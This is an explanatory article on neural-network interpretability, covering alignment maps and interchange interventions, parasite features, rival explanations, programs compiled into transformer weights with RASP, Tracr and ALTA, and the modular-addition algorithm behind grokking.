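3. In every layer, some setting of the activations would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the most likely to seem implausible. The researchers prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability 1, ignoring the rounding that real computers do. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. But the hand-built equality network from the previous section violates the assumption, which is why it was possible to rule out an algorithm for that network under any map.

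As a small example of how the proof works, suppose a network correctly computes whether two bits differ, and its hidden layer has different activations for each of the four inputs. A map can then recode the hidden layer as two numbers, p and q, each of which identifies the whole input. On the input (0,1), for instance, p and q both encode "(0,1)".

For any algorithm that does the task with one intermediate variable, V, p can stand for V. This always works on ordinary inputs, because p identifies the input and the input determines V. An interchange intervention replaces p with its value on a source input and leaves q as it was on the base input. If the two inputs differ, p and q now identify different inputs, which never happens when the network runs normally. The designer of the map is therefore free to match this combination to activations that make the rest of the network give whatever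 answer the algorithm predicts.

The table below shows the answers that two algorithms require. The first sets V to x and outputs 1 if V differs from y. The second sets V to "both bits are on" and outputs 1 if at least one bit is on and V is false. Each cell gives the first algorithm's answer, then the second's.

| Source of V | Base (0,0) | Base (0,1) | Base (1,0) | Base (1,1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
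| (0,0) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The network determines only the four cells on the diagonal, where the source and the base are the same input. The algorithms agree there because both solve the task. The designer of the map fills in the other twelve cells and can make them match either algorithm. A perfect match is therefore guaranteed, and is evidence only that the network gets the right answers and represents different inputs differently.

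The general proof does the same thing layer by layer, with an infinite table. Because the inputs can be numbered, a single real number can identify any of them. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist for every cell. Small changes to those activations don't change the answer, so there are infinitely many to choose from. Each cell can therefore have its own, which keeps the map reversible.

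### Random networks that pass the test

A map may be impossible to find in practice even if a proof shows that it exists. The researchers therefore ran distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation, and scored each map on swaps that were not used in the search.

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With a rotation as the map, the trained network's interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) for the algorithm that compares each pair dropped sharply in the third layer, as if that layer no longer stored the two comparisons. With the more powerful map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. But that map also reached over 80% in a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

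A more worrying test used networks whose algorithm was known. The inputs were three pairs of objects, and the answer was "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, does the same for the middle and last pairs, and returns "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks the middle pair once and combines the result with whether the first or last pair matches. The researchers trained some networks to store the first algorithm's variables in their second layer, and others to store the second algorithm's. With linear maps, the right algorithm scored perfectly and the wrong one scored about 0.75 or 0.65. With the powerful map, the two scored almost the same.

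The researchers also tried four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task about names. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet the search aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of all four sizes when their weights were random. It also found alignments with the trained models of 31 million and 70 million weights, which can't do the task, although these alignments were less accurate than the ones found before training. The researchers suspect that small models' activations bunch together late in training, which makes the information harder to reach.

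These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. Without an intervention, the map and its inverse cancel out, and a random network gives its usual useless answers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures only what happens after a swap, when the map determines the activations.

The maps failed for one algorithm for the equality task, whose intermediate variable was the first object itself rather than a comparison. Every map scored about 50% for it in the trained network. To find out why, the researchers trained the powerful map on only 1,000 swaps, and it scored over 99% on those same swaps. When trained on 1,280,000 swaps, it stayed below about 55% even on those, probably because it was too small to memorize so many. The network still had different activations for different first objects, but they were very close together whenever the comparisons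 came out the same.

So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasize how hard the maps were to learn. That is fair for the first-object algorithm, but the search for a map succeeded for several other algorithms, including in networks that had learned nothing.

### Allowing only linear maps

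The obvious response is to permit only linear maps, such as rotations, rather than more powerful ones. The proof then no longer works, because a rotation can't fill in the table one cell at a time. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable numbers, however many pairs of inputs there are. The experiments also support the restriction. Linear maps identified the right algorithm when it was known, and in the largest Pythia model they came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, once the model could do the task.

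The restriction to linear maps assumes something about how networks encode information, which researchers also want to investigate. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store information in a clearly non-linear way. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but a method that permits only linear maps would have trouble finding one.

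Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"). The neuron's activation is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes.

Now suppose someone proposes the absurd algorithm that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Let g be the new neuron's activation, and let s be the activation along the direction that controls the verb, which is plural if s is above zero. Say that s is −0.5 for any singular subject. A rotation by 45 degrees turns g and s into the coordinates (g + s)/√2 and (g − s)/√2. An experimenter then runs the model on a sentence about a man, but copies in the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman:

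| Sentence | g | s | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The man …" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.06 | −0.35 | is |
| "The woman …" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 1.06 | is |
| "The man …" after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.35 | are |

The swap changes "is" to "are", as the algorithm predicts, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. The rotated coordinate mixes a direction that only separates the inputs with one that only affects the output, and the swap transfers the difference in the first to the second. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

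In this example a rotation can raise s by at most 1, so it would fail if s started at −3. A linear map that also stretches or skews the space can raise s by any amount. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the two directions exist and the inputs form tight enough clusters along the first direction. They also prove a version for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

The researchers found parasites in real models without adding a neuron. They rotated the whole layer, then applied an arbitrary invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the number of the verb. Rotations alone had some effect but were much less consistent.

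The second experiment is more troubling because the algorithm was plausible. Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion weights, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and an established benchmark suggests it might use a "carry the one" variable. One can test this by running the model on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and swapping in the variable's value from a run on 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the model uses the variable, its answer should fall from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible maps could produce this effect, though pure rotations could not.

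Sutter and colleagues tested whether the match was real by moving the activations around the map's two-dimensional plane. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the model's answer went up or down by ten along the perpendicular diagonal. When they ran the same test on number agreement, which the model does perform, the two directions could coincide. They then deleted the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes, so the model barely needed the supposed carry variable to carry.

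Language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the deletion is strong evidence but not proof. Llama might also represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly. Pure rotations did fairly well in both experiments, since they found no consistent match where there probably was none. Restricting the maps helps, but even a linear map with a high IIA may have found a parasite.

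### Weighing the map against its accuracy

One could allow complicated maps but prefer an algorithm that fits well under a simple map to one that needs a complicated map. The results for Pythia with 410 million weights show the appeal of this idea. When the map was a reversible network with eight layers, the score was near perfect at every stage of training, and even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and linear maps approached it only at the end. Training evidently changed something about the model that the most powerful map's score did not reflect.

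*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that there is still no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its simplicity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property by itself, whether or not the network uses it. Proposed remedies included testing how much a probe could memorise and measuring the length of its description, but none became the accepted standard.

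Looking at how a map's complexity grows may help distinguish the theorem's maps from those that capture a real variable, without setting an exact penalty for complexity. In the example with two bits, the trivial map needed twelve cells filled in by hand. With a thousand inputs it would need 999,000. A map that captured a real variable would need no new entries as inputs were added, because the network's later layers would compute the right answer from the swapped value.

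It does not rule out parasites, though. The map in the gender example is a 45-degree rotation, which stays equally simple however many men and women appear in the sentences.

### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion that, if every map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm for its task. They think the feeling that it doesn't "really" implement most of them is about explanation. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want to know what it will do next. An algorithm explains the system if it helps to predict behaviour on inputs that were not used to match the algorithm to the system.

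Their example is a child who can judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the variable that seemed to mean "same" meant at most "same face". The prediction succeeds only if the system processes the new objects in a way that produces the right value of the variable, which is unlikely if the variable exists only in a researcher's contrived map.

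Another Pythia experiment supports this. The main experiments tested the map on new sentences, but the names in them had already appeared in the map's training data. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, even a complicated map could no longer align the algorithm with the random model, so the random model's perfect score in the main experiments had come from a false match. With the trained model, the complicated map still scored perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well.

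This is the best reply to the theorem, but it makes implementation depend on which inputs count as new. The random model passed with new sentences but failed with new names. A match that holds for new names might still fail in another language, and no finite series of tests can show that it holds for every possible input. That seems acceptable, since a claim about implementation has to specify a set of inputs anyway.

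Parasites also pass this test. If the model is shown a woman it has never read about, the gender neuron will still be at +1, so the swap will still produce a plural verb. We can detect the agreement parasite by running the model without intervening. The model writes "is" after "the woman", so it doesn't compute the same function as the algorithm. This rules out a match under the full definition of causal abstraction, but it doesn't affect a score based only on swaps. The carry parasite passes even this check, because the model adds correctly. To detect it, researchers had to look at where ordinary inputs lie in the plane and see what happened without the plane. A convincing claim of implementation therefore needs both a good score on new inputs and evidence that the network relies on the variable in normal use.

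### How many algorithms fit?

Even if a match passes all these tests, another algorithm, or the same algorithm in another part of the network, might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this possibility in networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether two bits differ. They searched it in two ways.

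In the first search, they tried every circuit that links the inputs to the output and found 85 that solved the task on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that every gate's value followed from the values of the gates before it. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, or 45,543 in total.

The second search started from the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas that compute the function, picked two, and looked for groups of neurons whose activations could represent the intermediate variables. They found 159 such matches with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

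As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match in the second search, and none had exactly one explanation in the first. These figures are undercounts, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits and, in the first search, considered only readings that assign a single neuron to each gate.

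The tasks were also extremely easy, which inflates the numbers. With two bits there are only four distinct inputs, apart from some random noise, so an intermediate variable has to get only four values right, and many different gates can do that. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, but those layers were tiny and the task was again a choice between two answers. The study proves that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but it doesn't show how many explanations would meet them for a network that does something difficult.

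Preferring the simplest explanation would not reliably fix this. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring circuits with fewer parts (sparsity) did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a different one just because it uses one more neuron.

Having several explanations is often harmless. They may describe the same steps in different amounts of detail, as the two versions of Euclid's method do. Explanations at the same level of detail can also coexist. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

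Having two explanations is harmful when they predict different results. The two readings of the small difference network predicted the same outputs on bits but different outputs on (7,4), so someone who relied on the wrong one would have mispredicted that output. In practice, this suggests treating two interpretations as equivalent, for a given set of inputs and interventions, if they predict the same output in every case. The two algorithms in the table of swaps are equivalent only if nobody intervenes on V.

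Many of the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted fall in between. If two perfect matches place the same variable in different neurons, each correctly predicts what happens when its own neurons are swapped, so both can be true. They conflict only if each is also supposed to be the only place the network gets its answer from on ordinary inputs. IIA doesn't test that, but deleting one group of neurons does. If the network still answers correctly, the group was either irrelevant or one of several redundant copies, and an engineer couldn't stop the behaviour by editing that group alone.

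## Programs compiled into transformer weights

Researchers can write a program and then calculate neural network weights that carry it out, without any training. Whoever wrote the program knows what each activation stands for, whereas nobody can look up which algorithm a trained network uses. People have compiled programs into neural networks since the early 1990s, and into transformers since 2021. A compiled network can run the algorithm it was built to run, but it is much less clear what we can learn from it about trained networks.

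### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per token, and a program builds new sequences from old ones.

| RASP operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tokens, indices | Provide the input tokens and their positions | Input vectors |
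| Elementwise operations | Calculate a new value at each position from the values already there | MLP layer |
| select | Compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition | Match between queries and keys in an attention head |
| aggregate | Averages a variable over the marked positions | The head's averaging of values |

Suppose we want to know how often each letter of "hello" occurs in the word. The select operation marks every pair of positions with the same letter. The selector_width operation then counts the marks for each position, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

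In RASP, only select and aggregate can move information between tokens, just as only attention can in a transformer. RASP also has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Elementwise operations are almost unrestricted, since a large enough MLP can approximate nearly any function. A single step in a very short RASP program can therefore involve a lot of computation.

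Weiss and colleagues could calculate how many layers and heads a program needed, but they still had to train a transformer to get the weights. They penalised both wrong outputs and attention patterns that differed from the program's. On one counting task, the trained transformer was 99.9% accurate.

### From code to weights

Two years later, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, replaced this training with a compiler. One of their examples is a program that calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

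```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr turns it into weights in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of which variables depend on which. Here is_x depends on the tokens, and frac_prevs depends on is_x and the positions.
2. List the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are.
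3. Turn each elementwise operation into an MLP layer and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts whose results it needs.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserve them throughout the network. A numerical variable gets one direction, and any other variable gets one for each possible value.
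6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. On an input of five tokens, the first of which is a marker that Tracr requires at the start, the variables have these values:

| Token | start marker | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
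| Position | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| is_x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | – | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| frac_prevs | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first attention layer does nothing, because a transformer starts with attention but this program starts with an elementwise step. The first MLP layer writes is_x. In the second attention layer, each token gives a score of 100 to the positions that the program selects, 50 to the start marker and 0 to everything else. Attention converts a score s into a share proportional to eˢ, so the selected positions get practically equal shares and the marker gets less than one part in 10²¹. The marker matters only when a program selects nothing, in which case it gets nearly all the attention. For "c", the head averages 1, 0 and 0 and writes 1/3. The last MLP layer does nothing.

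This network passes the test for implementation. If we set is_x for the first "x" to 0, its value for an "a", the outputs become 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, as the program implies.

Attention can only average, so counting the selected tokens takes two steps. The head averages over the selected tokens and the start marker, where the marker has value 1 and each selected token has value 0. With w selected tokens, the average is 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer computes w from it.

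### Compressing the compiled model

Reserving a direction for every variable in every layer wastes space, and trained networks are unlikely to do it. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They inserted a matrix wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, and trained only that matrix. The training penalised wrong outputs and any departure from the original activations after each layer.

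The fraction program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables the program needs mostly had their own dimensions. The directions for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, since the program only checks whether a token is "x". The positions were represented by overlapping directions, an example of superposition.

One compiled program sorts numbers by counting how many tokens are no larger than a given token, which gives that token's place in the sorted order, and then moving the token there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its activations no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed around 0.8. The compiler had used a separate direction for each possible place, while the compressed model seemed to store the place as a single number.

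Lindner and colleagues took this as a sign that compressed models may not stay faithful to their programs, but that may be too pessimistic. The model still appears to compute a place and then use it, so it might well implement the same algorithm under a different alignment map. Cosine similarity can't show whether it does, because it compares activations without translating them first. The experiment does show that a little training can make the compiler's labels wrong, even when the training objective includes preserving the layout.

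### Loops and interpreters

When an elementwise step combines several variables, Tracr stores a table with an entry for every combination of their values, and this table can become enormous. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with rules that mention only the variables that matter. It also allows loops by giving every layer the same weights and repeating the layer until a variable signals the end.

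One ALTA program checks whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each token starts with its own bit. In each layer, a running result moves one place to the right and flips if the bit there is 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, the tokens hold 1, 1, 1 after the first layer and 1, 1, 0 after the second, and the final 0 means the number of 1s is even. Another program solves SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 neurons.

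A compiler can also put an interpreter into the weights. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) shows how a transformer run in a loop can emulate a simple computer, with both the instructions and the memory in the transformer's input. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, March 2026) describes how the company Percepta executes programs inside a transformer while the transformer generates text.

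Such a system has to look up addresses quickly in a very long record of earlier steps. According to @austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, Percepta's answer is to give each attention head two-dimensional keys that lie on a parabola. For instance, if address i has the key (2i, −i²) and the query for address q is (q, 1), the score is

$$2qi - i^2 = q^2 - (q-i)^2$$

which is highest when i = q. The shape of the curve makes it possible to find the highest score without checking every key, so the transformer can execute millions of steps in seconds.

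When the weights encode an interpreter, however, the program is part of the input. Perfectly decompiling the weights would recover the interpreter but not the programs people run on it.

The most recent compilers add circuits to pretrained language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes earlier projects that put processors and a file system into Qwen, a family of open language models, then compiles a small trained network into one of these models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) compiles six-digit arithmetic into two open models without training. The circuits' non-zero weights made up less than 0.06% of each model's weights, and accuracy was 99.17% in one model and 100% in the other. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples reached 42% and 62%.

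Sah had to solve two problems that Tracr avoids. First, pretrained models rescale the residual stream before each layer, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, so a compiled variable would keep changing size. Sah stored a reference number alongside each variable. The model rescales both equally, so their ratio stays the same. Second, Sah had to widen the residual stream, by 1,140 dimensions in one of the models, because the original activations already varied along every direction and clearing some would have destroyed information.

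Most of these compilers rely at least partly on tests to show that the weights are right. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved that Cajal, their language for linear neurons, always compiles correctly, though its programs can use each variable only once.

### What a single pass can compute

A compiled network shows that transformers can run a particular algorithm, but finding out what they can't do requires theory. In a single pass, a transformer uses the same number of layers however long its input is. Sah explains that if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in that pass. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length, where a gate can check whether at least a set number of its inputs are on.

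TC⁰ contains multiplication, division and the odd-or-even problem, which another ALTA program solves in one layer by counting the 1s and looking up whether the count is odd. But TC⁰ probably excludes tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) gives depth-first search as a likely example. This is the method of exploring a maze by following each path to its end before backing up.

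A language model can overcome the limit by working step by step. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the number of passes can grow with the problem. In theory, a transformer that works this way is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The proofs assume unlimited steps and unlimited room for text, and some also assume unlimited precision. No real model meets these conditions, just as no real computer has the unlimited memory that Turing-completeness requires. Repeating the layers, as ALTA does, also removes the limit, and the model doesn't have to write out intermediate steps.

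An algorithm that a language model runs in a single pass therefore has to finish within the available layers. A longer algorithm has to keep some of its variables in the text.

### From "can" to "does"

Compiled weights establish that a transformer's weights can hold a program, but not that trained weights probably do. They are a tiny and unusual subset of possible weights, with many zeros and with directions at right angles to one another, and trained weights look quite different.

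*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studies a result from researchers at MIT, who reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could, without running any code, write out the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Only 815 of that network's 20,486 weights were non-zero, whereas nearly all the weights are non-zero in a network trained to play the game.

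Trained networks could still have programs despite this difference in appearance. Rotating the residual stream of a Tracr model would remove most of its tidiness without changing which program it runs. A better way to find out what training produces is to train networks on tasks that have a compiled solution.

Shaw and colleagues did this with the odd-or-even problem, training on sequences of up to 20 bits and testing on 21 to 40. The trained transformers coped with some longer sequences but failed when there were more 1s than they had met in training. That is how a network would behave if it counted the 1s and looked up the answer. The running-result algorithm handles any length and needs only 7 rules, compared with 31 for the lookup, but ordinary training didn't find it. The MLP layers did learn it when Shaw and colleagues trained them on the program's intermediate values. So the architecture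 was capable of the better algorithm, and the training was at fault. (Shaw and colleagues inferred what the networks had learned from their errors, without examining the activations.)

Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled search algorithms into networks that operate on graphs, trained similar networks on the same tasks, and compared their attention patterns. On breadth-first search, which explores outwards from a starting point in all directions at once, the trained networks averaged 95% accuracy and the best exceeded 99%. But their attention resembled the compiled version's only slightly, and only in the early steps. This doesn't rule out that they learned breadth-first search, because a network could perform it with a different pattern of attention. It does make high accuracy poor evidence that a network has learned the particular algorithm someone had in mind.

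Compiled programs also cover a biased sample of tasks, because someone has to know the algorithm first. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%, and training a network of the same shape gets 97%. Astra had no access to the images, so the comparison is uneven. Still, nobody has a program to compile for much of what trained networks do, and Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

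Some of the best evidence for program-like structure in trained weights comes from small edits to them. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a transformer that had learned SCAN commands but had seen "jump" only by itself, never in combinations such as "jump twice". A program written by a language model moved the vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the new action. This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the combinations from 0% to 99.8%. The network evidently already had a procedure for doing something twice that worked for different actions. Such a small edit would probably have failed if the network had memorised each combination separately.

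### Testing tools against a known answer

Compiled models are most useful for testing interpretability tools. Researchers can check a tool's explanation of a compiled model against the source program, whereas they can't easily tell whether an explanation of a trained network is right. Conmy and colleagues, for example, used Tracr models to evaluate a method for finding circuits automatically.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to recover the whole program. They compiled about 533,000 randomly generated RASP programs into transformer weights and trained another transformer to turn the weights back into code. When this second transformer wrote whole programs by itself, it reproduced 26% of the test programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. In one mismatch, one version took the absolute value of a count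 and the other replaced negative values with zero. A count is never negative, so both were correct. Counting only exact matches would therefore mark some correct programs as wrong.

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could decompile hand-designed weights much better. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and told them not to run it. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Decompiling an ordinarily trained network is harder, and Thurnherr and Riesen warned that their method might not work on dense, unstructured weights.

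A tool that does well on compiled models may be relying on their layout. In a Tracr model, one can find every variable by inspecting the dimensions one at a time, which doesn't work when variables overlap. Tracr's attention is also all-or-nothing, and its programs give definite answers, while circuits in language models often only make some next words slightly more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a tool. Failure isn't always conclusive either, since a tool might depend on some property that only trained networks have.

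One more realistic test is to train an existing language model to imitate a compiled one. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-2 for three tasks: checking brackets, adding integers and counting the letter x. They trained it to give the right answers and to have activations from which a linear map could recover the compiled model's variables. Accuracy was between 95% and 99.9%. Adding noise to the directions that held the variables did far more damage than adding noise elsewhere, so the model was using them.

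But it didn't always use them the way the program would. On bracket sequences three times as long as before, accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 88.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. On counting sequences three times as long, accuracy fell to 2.8%. So the injected program reliably describes what the counting model computes only on inputs that resemble the model's training data.

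## Algorithms recovered from small trained networks

An ordinary trained network has no source program, so researchers have to recover its algorithm from its weights. The best-studied example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used p = 113. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs for thousands of steps, as if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the test pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers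 call this sudden late generalization grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

### Adding on a circle

The trained network places the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle

$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi k a}{p}$$

The network adds two numbers by adding their angles. When the sum reaches p, the angle has completed a full circle and starts again from zero, as does the remainder after division by p.

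The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add the angles directly. It uses two identities from school trigonometry instead:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

It then gives each possible answer c a score, using a third identity:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}=\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c+\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

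The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The input weights supply the sines and cosines of a and b, and the attention and MLP layers multiply them. The output weights alone compute the third identity, because cos θ_c and sin θ_c are constants for each c.

With p = 7 we can follow the steps by hand. Take a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1. The point for 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the point for 6 has cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The first two identities give

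$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=(-0.90)(0.62)-(0.43)(-0.78)=-0.22$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=(0.43)(0.62)+(-0.90)(-0.78)=0.97$$

This is the point for 2, which is correct, since 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
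| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

On the first circle, 1 and 3 are next to the right answer and score only 0.38 less. The second circle arranges the numbers differently, and adding its scores increases the lead to 1.60. With p = 113, the lead on any one circle is even smaller because the neighbours score 0.998, so the network needs several circles.

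A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into regular waves, shows which circles the network uses. Nanda and colleagues found only six of the 56 possible frequencies in the input weights, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They then approximated the network's scores with a sum of cosines at these five frequencies. This formula has only one adjustable number per frequency, but it explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million scores (113 for each pair of inputs).

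They also intervened on the network. Its original loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Intervention | Effect on the loss |
| --- | --- |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | Rises by 3% |
| Delete every other frequency from the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency | Falls by 50% |
| Delete those ten directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than random guessing |

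Deleting the parts of the computation that the account leaves out improved the network's performance, so those parts were mostly noise. These tests are also less open to the objections against learned alignment maps. Nanda and colleagues read the ten directions off the output weights instead of searching for directions that would make an intervention succeed. They then found that the network failed without those ten directions.

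The account is weaker for the middle of the network. The other 79 neurons fit a single frequency less well, and it was unclear how ReLU units, which can't multiply, computed the products that the identities require.

### Before the sudden improvement

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could watch the network learn it. They tracked two losses during training. To measure how well the circles work by themselves, they computed the loss with only the five frequencies left in the scores. They also removed those frequencies and computed the loss on the training pairs, which measures how well the network could do from memory alone.

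The network memorized the training pairs for the first 1,400 steps. Until about step 9,400, the circles then worked better and better and the network relied less on memory, but its loss on unseen pairs barely changed. That loss fell sharply only in the next few thousand steps, when the network discarded the memorized answers. These networks grokked only with weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, or some similar pressure. Nanda and colleagues think the network ended up using the circles because they need smaller weights than memorizing does.

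*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the change as a competition between a circuit that memorizes and one that generalizes, and hypothesizes that no other kind of circuit matters much for the loss on this task. If so, the network contained both procedures for thousands of steps, and the question of which one it implemented had no clear answer. At step 9,000, someone who looked only at test accuracy would have concluded that the network had no general method, although most of one was already in its weights.

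### Clocks and pizzas

A small change to the architecture can change which algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the name "Clock" for the method described above. The Clock has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies each token's value by a share of attention that depends on the input. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one in which every token always received the same attention. The first learned the Clock, and the second learned a different method that they call the Pizza.

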